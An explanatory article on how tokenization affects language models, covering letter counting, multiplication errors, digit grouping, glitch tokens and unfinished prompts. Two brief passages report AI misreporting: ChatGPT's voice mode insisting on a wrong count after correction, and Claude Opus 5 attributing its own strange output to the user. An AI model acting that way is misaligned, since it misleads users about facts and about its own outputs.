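In September 2026, a video of ChatGPT's voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen" went viral. The chatbot spelled the word correctly but said it had three e's, and kept to that answer when the user pointed out the fourth (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*). It also said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one.

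The video is therefore poor evidence about GPT-6, but it does show that a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The comparison with written spelling is imperfect because a voice model may not represent spoken letters as separate text tokens.

Correct answers to the plain "strawberry" question are weak evidence too, since models may have memorised them. The large letter-counting tests used older or smaller models, so the evidence about the best models of late 2026 is mostly indirect. Dai and Fan found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could count up to 317 identical items with only a few isolated slips. Smaller models have also become fairly good at related tasks. With four examples and no reasoning, the versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the correct length of 70%, 88% and 96% of strings.

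*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions, including some about editing and reordering text. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the set was harder for models than a random selection would be. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception.

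Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and sampled several answers to each. The five best models averaged only an 86% chance of getting all four variants right four times in a row. This shows that a model can be right almost every time and still fail when a question is slightly reworded or repeated, though this was not a test of letter counting.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes an even stricter measure, the *zero-error horizon*. This is the largest problem size up to which a model answers every problem correctly when it has to give only the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A horizon of 10 would require correct answers for all 2,046 strings of up to 10 digits, and a single mistake on a 5-digit string would reduce the horizon to 4 or less. A viral video can show one such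 mistake, but not how often the model makes them.

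## Why do language models get long multiplication wrong?

Many models multiply badly even though they receive each digit of a number as its own token, so the digits aren't hidden the way the letters of a word are. Multiplication is also much harder for them than addition. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each size. It added five-digit numbers without a mistake, but it multiplied correctly only 82% of the time for two-digit numbers, 43% for three-digit, 13% for four-digit and 5% for five-digit.

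Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, so some decline in accuracy is unsurprising. The mistakes of small trained networks also tend to cluster in the middle digits of the product, which is harder to explain.

### Columns and carries

Take 1,234 × 5,678. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ = 4 and b₀ = 8. A *partial product* is one digit of the first number times one digit of the second. Column k of the answer collects all the partial products whose positions add up to k:

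s_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i · b_j

Adding the carry from the column to the right, r_{k−1}, gives the running sum. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry:

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Running sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
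| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 7,006,652.

In a product of two four-digit numbers, such as 7,312 × 6,489, the middle digits are harder to get right than the first or last. The thousands column has four partial products, more than any other, and its carry depends on six more from the columns to its right. The last digit needs only one partial product. Columns further left depend on still more than the thousands column, but a rough estimate usually settles the first digit. In this example, 7.3 × 6.5 is about 47, so the answer starts with a 4.

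A small error in a carry can also change several digits to its left. If the carry into the ten-thousands column were 5 instead of 6, that column would come to 39 instead of 40, the next to 19 instead of 20, and the product to 6,996,652 instead of 7,006,652. A model that writes from left to right has to write the first digit, 6 or 7, before any of the digits it depends on.

### Training that never reaches the middle digits

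Bai and colleagues made the task easier for their small network by giving each digit its own token and writing all numbers backward, units first, so that the network could produce the answer in the same order as the carries. The network had two layers, each with four attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel), and was trained on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers.

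A model trained only on problems and their answers got about 1% of products completely right, though about 81% of individual digits were correct. It scored the same on the problems it had trained on, so it hadn't memorised the answers either. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The penalties for the units, tens and leading digits quickly dropped to almost zero, and the penalty for the hundreds digit followed later. The network never learned the remaining four digits, even though nearly all of the later corrections to its weights came from them. Bai and colleagues conclude that it was stuck in a *local optimum*, a state that no small adjustment of the weights improves. That is plausible for this task, since multiplying one more pair of digits correctly barely improves the prediction of a middle digit until the network also adds the result to the other products.

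The first remedy was *implicit chain-of-thought training*. At the start, each training example included the working before the answer. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48, then 360, then the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of working from the left, until only the problem and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

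The second remedy used no worked steps. Bai and colleagues returned to answers alone but added a side task to the training objective. At each digit of the answer, a simple formula had to read the running sum from the output of the second layer's attention heads. For 1,234 × 5,678, the targets would be 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20 and 7, and a final 0 for the empty eighth column. The total penalty was

L = L_next + λ · (mean squared error of the running sums)

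where L_next is the usual next-token penalty and λ is a constant. The two-layer network then reached 99%. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it worked its way inward.

### How the successful network multiplies

With only two layers, the network has little capacity to multiply and add at the same position. Bai and colleagues found that the network trained with vanishing steps splits the work between layers. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time, which lets it form their product and store it at the current position. In the second layer, the position that produces an answer digit attends to the earlier positions that hold the products it needs.

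The hundreds digit of 1,234 × 5,678, for example, depends on 2×8, 3×7, 4×6 and the carry from the tens column. The network stores 2×8 at the position of the 8 in 5,678 and the other two products at the position of the 6. It stores the two products for the tens column at the position of the first answer digit. To write the hundreds digit, the second layer collects all five products.

The network trained on answers alone lacked these links. When the researchers changed a single digit of a factor, the middle digits of its answer did not change as they should have. Probes also recovered the running sum much less accurately from this network than from the successful one. Recovering a number with a probe is only weak evidence that the network uses it, as the letter-counting experiments showed. The side task is better evidence because it changed only what the network had to represent, and the network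 then learned to multiply.

### Architecture, objective or format?

The same two-layer network can hold a complete solution, so its architecture does not rule out four-digit multiplication, though it might make the solution hard to find. The next-token objective alone doesn't explain the failure, because training with vanishing steps used that objective throughout and changed only the text. The failure therefore seems to come from the combination of this network, training by small adjustments, and text that contains only answers.

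A change of format can be enough to overcome the obstacle. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit products with no worked steps. It got 1% right when the digits were adjacent, but 89%, 80% and 78% in three training runs when a space token separated them. The objective, architecture and type of problem were the same. As in the earlier experiment, the network learned the outer digits first, and without spaces it never learned the middle ones.

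Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because each one gives the network a free position just before an answer digit, where it can compute that digit. Without a space, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next. But the spaces also lengthen the sequence, which gives the network more computation, and they did only one training run without spaces. Putting spaces only in the factors, or only in the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

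They also looked for the carry inside the network. At the space before a digit, the network's activity lay on a ring, and the position around the ring corresponded to the incoming carry, which could be as high as 30. To test whether the network used this, they took pairs of problems with carries of 10 and 5 and, nearly always, the same column sum. They then copied the activity at that space from the second problem into the first. With a column sum of 60, the digit should change from 0 (60 + 10 = 70) to 5 (60 + 5 = 65). When they copied the activity after the fifth of the six layers, the thousands digit changed as predicted in 84% of cases.

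This shows that the position holds something the network uses to choose the digit. That information could be the running sum rather than the carry, since the column sums matched. For the ten-thousands column, the information first appeared at a neighbouring position and later moved to the correct one. The network's remaining mistakes were almost always off by one, which is the error a slightly wrong angle on the ring would produce.

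*Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of having it imitate text, can also make models multiply correctly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes training on multiplication examples, only a fraction of which, such as 10% or 25%, included worked steps. The model's most probable response was almost never right after next-token training, but it was right 100% of the time after reinforcement learning. In some runs, randomly sampled responses were already correct before reinforcement learning about as often as the training examples included steps. So the model could probably already multiply when it wrote out the steps, but it defaulted to the shorter, more common format without them.

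Changing just the training text, the objective or the format was enough for the small networks to learn the middle digits, so none of these is the only reason they had stalled there.

### Rules of thumb instead of an algorithm

These networks learned only multiplication. A general language model learns arithmetic from web pages, textbooks and code, and may predict that text adequately without learning to carry.

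In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer shifted. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to produce the correct answers.

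Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem lies in a certain range or fits a certain pattern. No single rule has to identify 158, because the effects of many weak rules add up. Suppose a second rule made results ending in 8 more probable. Together, the two rules would raise 158, 168 and 178 above the other results, and a third rule could then raise one of those three above the others. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following rules of this kind, and call the method a "bag of heuristics".

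Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models' vectors for a number n closely fit the formula

helix(n) = C · [n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a grid of fitted weights. The first entry grows with the size of the number. Each cosine and sine pair acts like the hand of a clock that returns to its starting point after T steps. On the clock with ten steps, each step is 36°, so 27 points to 252° and 48 points to 288°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, or five steps. The sum therefore ends in 5, and the other clocks and the size help to identify it as 75.

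To check that the models use these clocks, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real vector for a number with the one from the formula. For addition, the replacement had 86% of the real vector's effect on the correct answer. For multiplying by 1.5, it had only 66%, while a general-purpose compression of the vectors had 85%. The clocks therefore explain small sums well but leave out part of what the models use to multiply.

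The two accounts may describe the same neurons in different ways. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the size of a number, and one that responds to a particular last digit could be reading the ten-step clock. Both studies used only numbers short enough to fit in a single token. For longer numbers, a model that can find 75 or 158 this way still needs a way to carry from one token to the next, which neither study tested.

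### Wrong digits that keep the right parity

The clocks might explain an unusual pattern in recent multiplication errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers, and required them to answer immediately. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even), so a wrong digit should match the right one's parity by chance about 44% of the time.

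| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

When the correct tens digit is 5, Qwen3.5-2B nearly always writes an odd digit. A digit's parity and its remainder when divided by 5 are together enough to identify it, so a model that tracked the two separately and got only the remainder wrong would make this kind of mistake. The network that Bai and colleagues trained by gradually removing the intermediate steps also keeps parity separate. It represents the ten digits as two parallel pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the Qwen models, so this explanation remains a guess.

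Only the Qwen lineage shows this pattern, and tokenization alone cannot explain why. Llama's tokenizer groups digits, but separating them with spaces did not produce the pattern, and Gemma lacks it despite always receiving single digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate for the pattern to show. But on three-digit products, 91% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity, even though it got only 26.5% of the answers right.

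The errors look different in the highest columns, where most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by exactly one (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column), which suggests faulty carries. Its wrong answers differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Some models receive long numbers in groups of up to three digits, and the direction of the grouping affects their accuracy at arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) made the models group from the right by adding commas. Grouped from the left, the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 becomes 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36. Grouped from the right, it becomes 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536.

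| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| From the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |

The tokens line up when the digits are grouped from the right. The last pair gives 080 + 456 = 536, the middle pair gives 302 + 529 = 831, and the first pair gives 8 + 3 = 11. Each sum is one token of the answer.

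When digits are grouped in threes from the left, the answer's tokens don't line up with those of the numbers being added. The first pair of tokens gives 830 + 352 = 1,182, and a carry from the second pair makes it 1,183. The second pair leaves 153 and the third gives 6, so the answer is 11,831,536. Because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers added, it splits into 118, 315 and 36. The second token combines the last digit of 1,183 with the first two of 153, and the third combines the last digit of 153 with the 6.

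Grouping digits from the right raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. With the default grouping, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both of the numbers added. In these cases, every wrong answer of the right length had the first three digits correct and the fourth, which is the first digit of the next token, wrong.

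Singh and Strouse also ruled out two simpler explanations. The symbol # worked about as well as commas, so the improvement did not depend on commas being common in training data. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so the extra computation that comes with more tokens does not explain the improvement either. Because the experiment changed the encoding and kept the model fixed, it is strong evidence that the grouping caused most of these errors. Larger models were less sensitive to the grouping.

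Llama 3.1 also groups digits from the left. *IGC* (2025) points out that a digit's place value then depends on the length of the whole number. The token "123" stands for 1,230 in 1234 but for 12,300 in 12345. To multiply two numbers, the network has to determine the place values in both before it can line up the columns.

The effect persisted in more recent models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models of 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Most of the mistakes were misalignments or "close carry" errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5.

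GPT-5 groups digits in threes and did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no token incomplete. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to receive groups of three, misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places. Gemini and Gemma receive single digits and usually shifted by one place. But the single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because it is harder to keep track of position in a long row of single digits.

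### How well the models of 2026 multiply

The answer depends heavily on whether a model has to respond at once, can write out its working, or can run a program.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 four-digit products. They switched reasoning off, so the models had to answer at once, and showed each model ten solved examples first.

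| Model | Four-digit products correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

The best of these models have nearly mastered the task the small network failed, without writing any steps. Their developers have not explained the improvement, but it may well come from more training on arithmetic as well as from size. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by their scores, because they ran them through outside providers whose settings they could not control. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% when they ran it themselves. They also could not force GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to start with the answer, as they did with the other models.

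Small models still fail on much shorter numbers. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Gemma 4 E2B was right 40% of the time when multiplying two two-digit numbers, 2.6% of the time with two three-digit numbers, and 0.8% of the time with a three-digit and a four-digit number.

The number of digits is only a rough measure of difficulty, since zeros contribute no partial products. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) therefore defines a problem's load as its total number of digits times its number of nonzero digits. The load of 1,234 × 5,678 is 8 × 8 = 64, while that of 1,000 × 5,000 is 8 × 2 = 16. Accuracy fell sharply as the load rose and was often close to zero above 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. The pattern was similar for problems in text, images and audio.

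When a model writes out its steps, the difficulty moves from the whole product to the individual steps. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79. It correctly writes 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but then adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help a model if the steps are too large. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained a small transformer to write out all the partial products and then add as many as nine of them in a single step. It usually got the partial products right but the sum wrong, and its accuracy on multiplication never exceeded 8%. For division, Kasliwal broke the work into single-digit steps and taught the simpler skills first, and accuracy rose from 4.0% to 86.7%. The model still got nothing right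 with four-digit numbers, which were longer than any in its training. On numbers of lengths seen in training, a six-layer network built by Satariyan and colleagues reached 100% accuracy when it could write out its working.

Models can lose track of a calculation with many steps, even when each step is easy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, most of them from 2024, to work out sums of single-digit products, such as 3×2 + 6×5, step by step. All seven got every sum right with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 such products, and two five-digit numbers 25, although a model that works column by column never has to add more than five of them at once.

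Some 2026 models can multiply numbers of up to nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, tests models on seven multiplication problems, five times each, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 10. The test does not separate models that reasoned first from models that answered at once, so it mainly shows what users can expect from a model without a calculator. It also has only seven problems, and numbers as regular as 123,456,789 may well appear in training data together with their products.

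Models have improved since 2025, but the progress is hard to measure exactly. An earlier account of the same test, *are llms any good at mental math*, gives average scores of 96% for multiplying two-digit numbers, 66% for four-digit numbers, 10% for seven-digit numbers and 0% for nine-digit numbers. The last score is unreliable because the program that checked the answers had rounded the correct 18-digit product, so it could have marked an exact answer wrong.

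A short program can multiply whole numbers of almost any length exactly, so the remaining risk is in how the model uses it. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew to 100 digits. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly. Both could happen just as easily in multiplication.

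*IGC* builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B so that the model does not have to write a program. The calculator still has to recover the numbers from the model's tokens. It lines the digits up from the left, as Llama's tokenizer does, so it needs an extra step to shift the digits to their correct place values before calculating.

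## What other errors come from cutting text into tokens?

Models miscount letters and misalign digits even when the tokens are common in their training data. Tokenization causes stranger errors when a token is almost absent from that data, or when a prompt ends partway through a token. It also makes some languages take much more computation to process than others.

### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

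In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models by the similarity of their vectors. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, the same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions responded to some of the strings with evasions such as "I can't hear you" and to others with insults.

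They then asked that version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. ChatGPT also got 374 of these wrong. About 241 were fragments of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so, roughly one in 400 of the vocabulary, produced the bizarre replies. Researchers now call these *glitch tokens*.

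In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers soon traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward by posting one number after another. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* adds that " davidjl" is the shortened name of another counter, davidjl123.

### Why a token can stay untrained

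The likely explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary on one collection of text and trained the models on another. The counters' names appeared often enough in the first collection to get their own tokens. A later filter probably removed their posts, which contained little but numbers, so those tokens rarely or never appeared in the training text.

Besides the input vector that the network looks up for each token, many models store a separate output vector u, which helps set the token's probability. If h is the network's activity just before it predicts the next token, the penalty changes with u at the rate

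(p − y) · h

where p is the probability the network gave the token, and y is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0, so every correction makes the token less probable. Its input vector gets no corrections from the text at all and keeps values close to its random start, or shrinks toward zero if the training program steadily reduces all weights. The model therefore has no usable information about the token when it reads it, and has learned never to write it.

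Frequency counts support this account. *Glitch Token Catalog* searched a recreation of GPT-2's training text for the model's rarest tokens, and most of those tested behaved as glitch tokens. Some may have been very rare in the training text rather than absent. One reader noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated the counters' names as numbers, which would make sense if its training text contained a few of those names next to numbers.

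Tokens can also go unused because byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces it needed to build longer tokens. In the "berry", "merry" and "straw" example, the finished tokenizer cuts the whole text into only four of its 17 tokens: "berry", "m", "erry" and "straw". The other 13, including "err" and "stra", never appear, even if the model trains on exactly the same text as the tokenizer. GPT-2's vocabulary has such leftovers too, such as "GoldMagikarp" (token 42,202), which is part of the later token " SolidGoldMagikarp" (token 43,453).

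### Finding glitch tokens

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow, but an untrained vector should be recognisable without running the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) automatically searched many models for such vectors. They ranked tokens by signs of missing training in the weights, such as a very short input vector or a close resemblance to entries known to be unused, then confirmed the strongest candidates by asking the model to repeat them.

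A search for short vectors misses some of the tokens that confuse models. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens with very short vectors in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, but these were reserved entries and rare bytes that no user would type. Many of the tokens that confused OpenAI's models had unusually long vectors. They included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites and words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word in Malayalam.

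Later methods look for other signs of glitch tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for the tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, so their method does not depend on what the vectors look like. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed only the output weights of gpt-oss and found a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported, but one known case is little evidence of how many others the method would miss.

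The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and give the length of every token in their vocabularies. The results for six of the models follow.

| Model | Vocabulary | Cannot repeat the token | Fails at least one of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |
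| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |

These shares are far above the one in 400 that Rumbelow and Watkins called truly weird. The test requires an exact copy, so a model fails if it turns "ysics" into "physics". The last column also includes failures caused by ordinary weakness at spelling and counting letters. The table is therefore evidence that models of 2026 still mishandle many vocabulary entries, but weaker evidence that a tenth of their tokens are untrained.

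### What a glitch token reveals about a model's origins

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" also turned up in models that OpenAI did not make. GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and Microsoft's Phi-2 both reused GPT-2's tokenizer, including its unused tokens, and so had the same error. EleutherAI later trained its Pythia models with a different tokenizer, which does not seem to have the problem, according to a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's post.

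Land and Bartolo found that newer models also inherit glitch tokens. Llama 3, Qwen and StableLM 2 share glitch tokens from GPT-4's tokenizer, and one of Mistral's "medium" models failed on tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary.

This lets researchers learn about a closed model from an open one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card states that its tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary, so Finke could pick out suspicious tokens from the published weights of gpt-oss and then use them to trigger errors in GPT-5. As a control, Finke gave the Chinese phrases to Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, and it always translated them correctly.

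A shared glitch token is therefore good evidence that two models share a tokenizer, but it says little about their developers' skill. A shared tokenizer is a less reliable sign of shared glitch tokens, because one developer's training text may include strings that the other's lacks. Size or training can also matter, since the larger Llama model in the table failed on 28% fewer tokens than the smaller one.

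### Repairing them

If an untrained vector is the cause, the model should do better when it receives the same text as different tokens. The simplest way to do this is to delete the rule that creates the glitch token, but other tokens may depend on that rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", a token that had worked well. Across the vocabulary, deleting such rules repaired 41% of the glitch tokens but broke so many normal ones that the total number of glitch tokens rose.

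Tang and colleagues instead left the tokenizer unchanged and replaced glitch tokens after it had run. For each glitch token, their program searches the vocabulary for other token sequences that produce the same text, tests the most promising ones on the model and stores the best. It substitutes the stored sequence whenever the glitch token appears in a prompt. In one example, a model given "fortawesome", a name associated with an icon library, described a game about building forts. With the substitute tokens, it described the icon library.

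On average, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens in the ten models and did not affect text without them. On questions about names, exact copying and code completion that involved glitch tokens, accuracy rose from 45% to 68%. The weights stayed the same, so the original encoding must have caused the errors that disappeared. But some of these errors probably came from awkward fragments rather than untrained vectors, because the loose definition covers both.

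Splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes worked much less well, repairing only 48–54% of them in the three models tested. These models were trained on little text split this way, as was also true in the letter-counting experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

Other repairs change the model. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe GlitchEdit, which blends a glitch token's vector with those of normal neighbours. It fixed 58% of glitch tokens in the *GlitchPatch* tests. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) add a small set of weights that switches on only when a glitch token appears. They report repairing 87% of glitch tokens, but the same method repaired 71% in the *GlitchPatch* tests, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

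### Prompts that end partway through a token

Even well-trained tokens can cause errors if a prompt ends partway through one. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " Paris", including the space, is one token. In the table below, ␣ marks a space and dots separate tokens.

| Prompt | Tokens received | Token needed next | The same text in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The · ␣capital · ␣of · ␣France · ␣is | ␣Paris | ␣is · ␣Paris |
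| The capital of France is␣ | The · ␣capital · ␣of · ␣France · ␣is · ␣ | Paris | ␣is · ␣Paris |
| There was no | There · ␣was · ␣no | body | ␣was · ␣nobody |

The second prompt differs from the first only by a space at the end. To continue it with "Paris", the model has to choose a token that almost never follows a separate space token in its training text. In the third row, the user has typed the first two letters of "nobody". The tokenizer encodes that word as one token, so in training " no" was hardly ever followed by "body". The token " no" is therefore strong evidence that the word has ended.

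Better training would not fix this error, because even a perfect next-token predictor would give "body" a very low probability after " no". That prediction is correct for the text it learned from. But with enough text, a model can learn which letters a token contains.

Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, measured how often models split text in ways that their own tokenizer would not. In Llama 2, 1.5% of the 64 most probable next tokens at each step would have created such a split, and together they held only 0.18% of the probability. But these rare cases add up over a long text, and 53% of the 400-token English texts that Llama 2 wrote contained at least one such split.

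The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, which causes errors when a program has to recover the exact tokens, for example to read a message hidden in a model's choice of words. If the model generates the tokens "no" and "body" but the receiver's tokenizer produces the single token "nobody", the receiver decodes the wrong message. With hidden messages of 128 bits, this happened in about 5–10% of texts, depending on the model. Yan and Murawaki eliminated the errors by removing every candidate token that would not be recovered after converting the tokens to text and back.

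For unfinished prompts, the usual repair is *token healing*. The program deletes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, but only among tokens that begin with the deleted text. If r is that text, each permitted token t gets the probability

P(t) = p(t) / Σ p(t′), summed over all tokens t′ that begin with r

The deleted text after "There was" is " no", so the model can choose " no", " nobody", " nothing" or " not". Backing up by one token is not always enough, because the natural token may start earlier. The problem occurs mostly in autocomplete and code editors, where people stop typing in the middle of a word. In a chat, a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the model does not have to finish the user's last word.

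Some odd replies to unfinished prompts have nothing to do with tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes how Claude Opus 5, given only "see the below" and a dash, produced strange text and then attributed it to the user. *GlitchPatch* cites this as a glitch token in a current model. But the words in the prompt are all common, and *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suggests that the model was filling in the missing part of the message.

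### The same text in different languages

A tokenizer learns the most merges for the languages most common in its training text. It splits other languages into smaller pieces, so the same sentence takes more tokens in those languages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages under its old and new tokenizers.

| Language | GPT-4 tokenizer | GPT-4o tokenizer |
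|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

Under the old tokenizer, the greeting took almost six times as many tokens in Telugu as in English. It also cost almost six times as much where developers charge by the token. The model's input could hold only about a sixth as much Telugu text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

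The new tokenizer narrowed the gap by roughly doubling the vocabulary. This may also be why the vocabulary contains the Abkhaz words and Chinese spam phrases that became glitch tokens, since a larger vocabulary has room for more languages but also for more strings that rarely appear in training.

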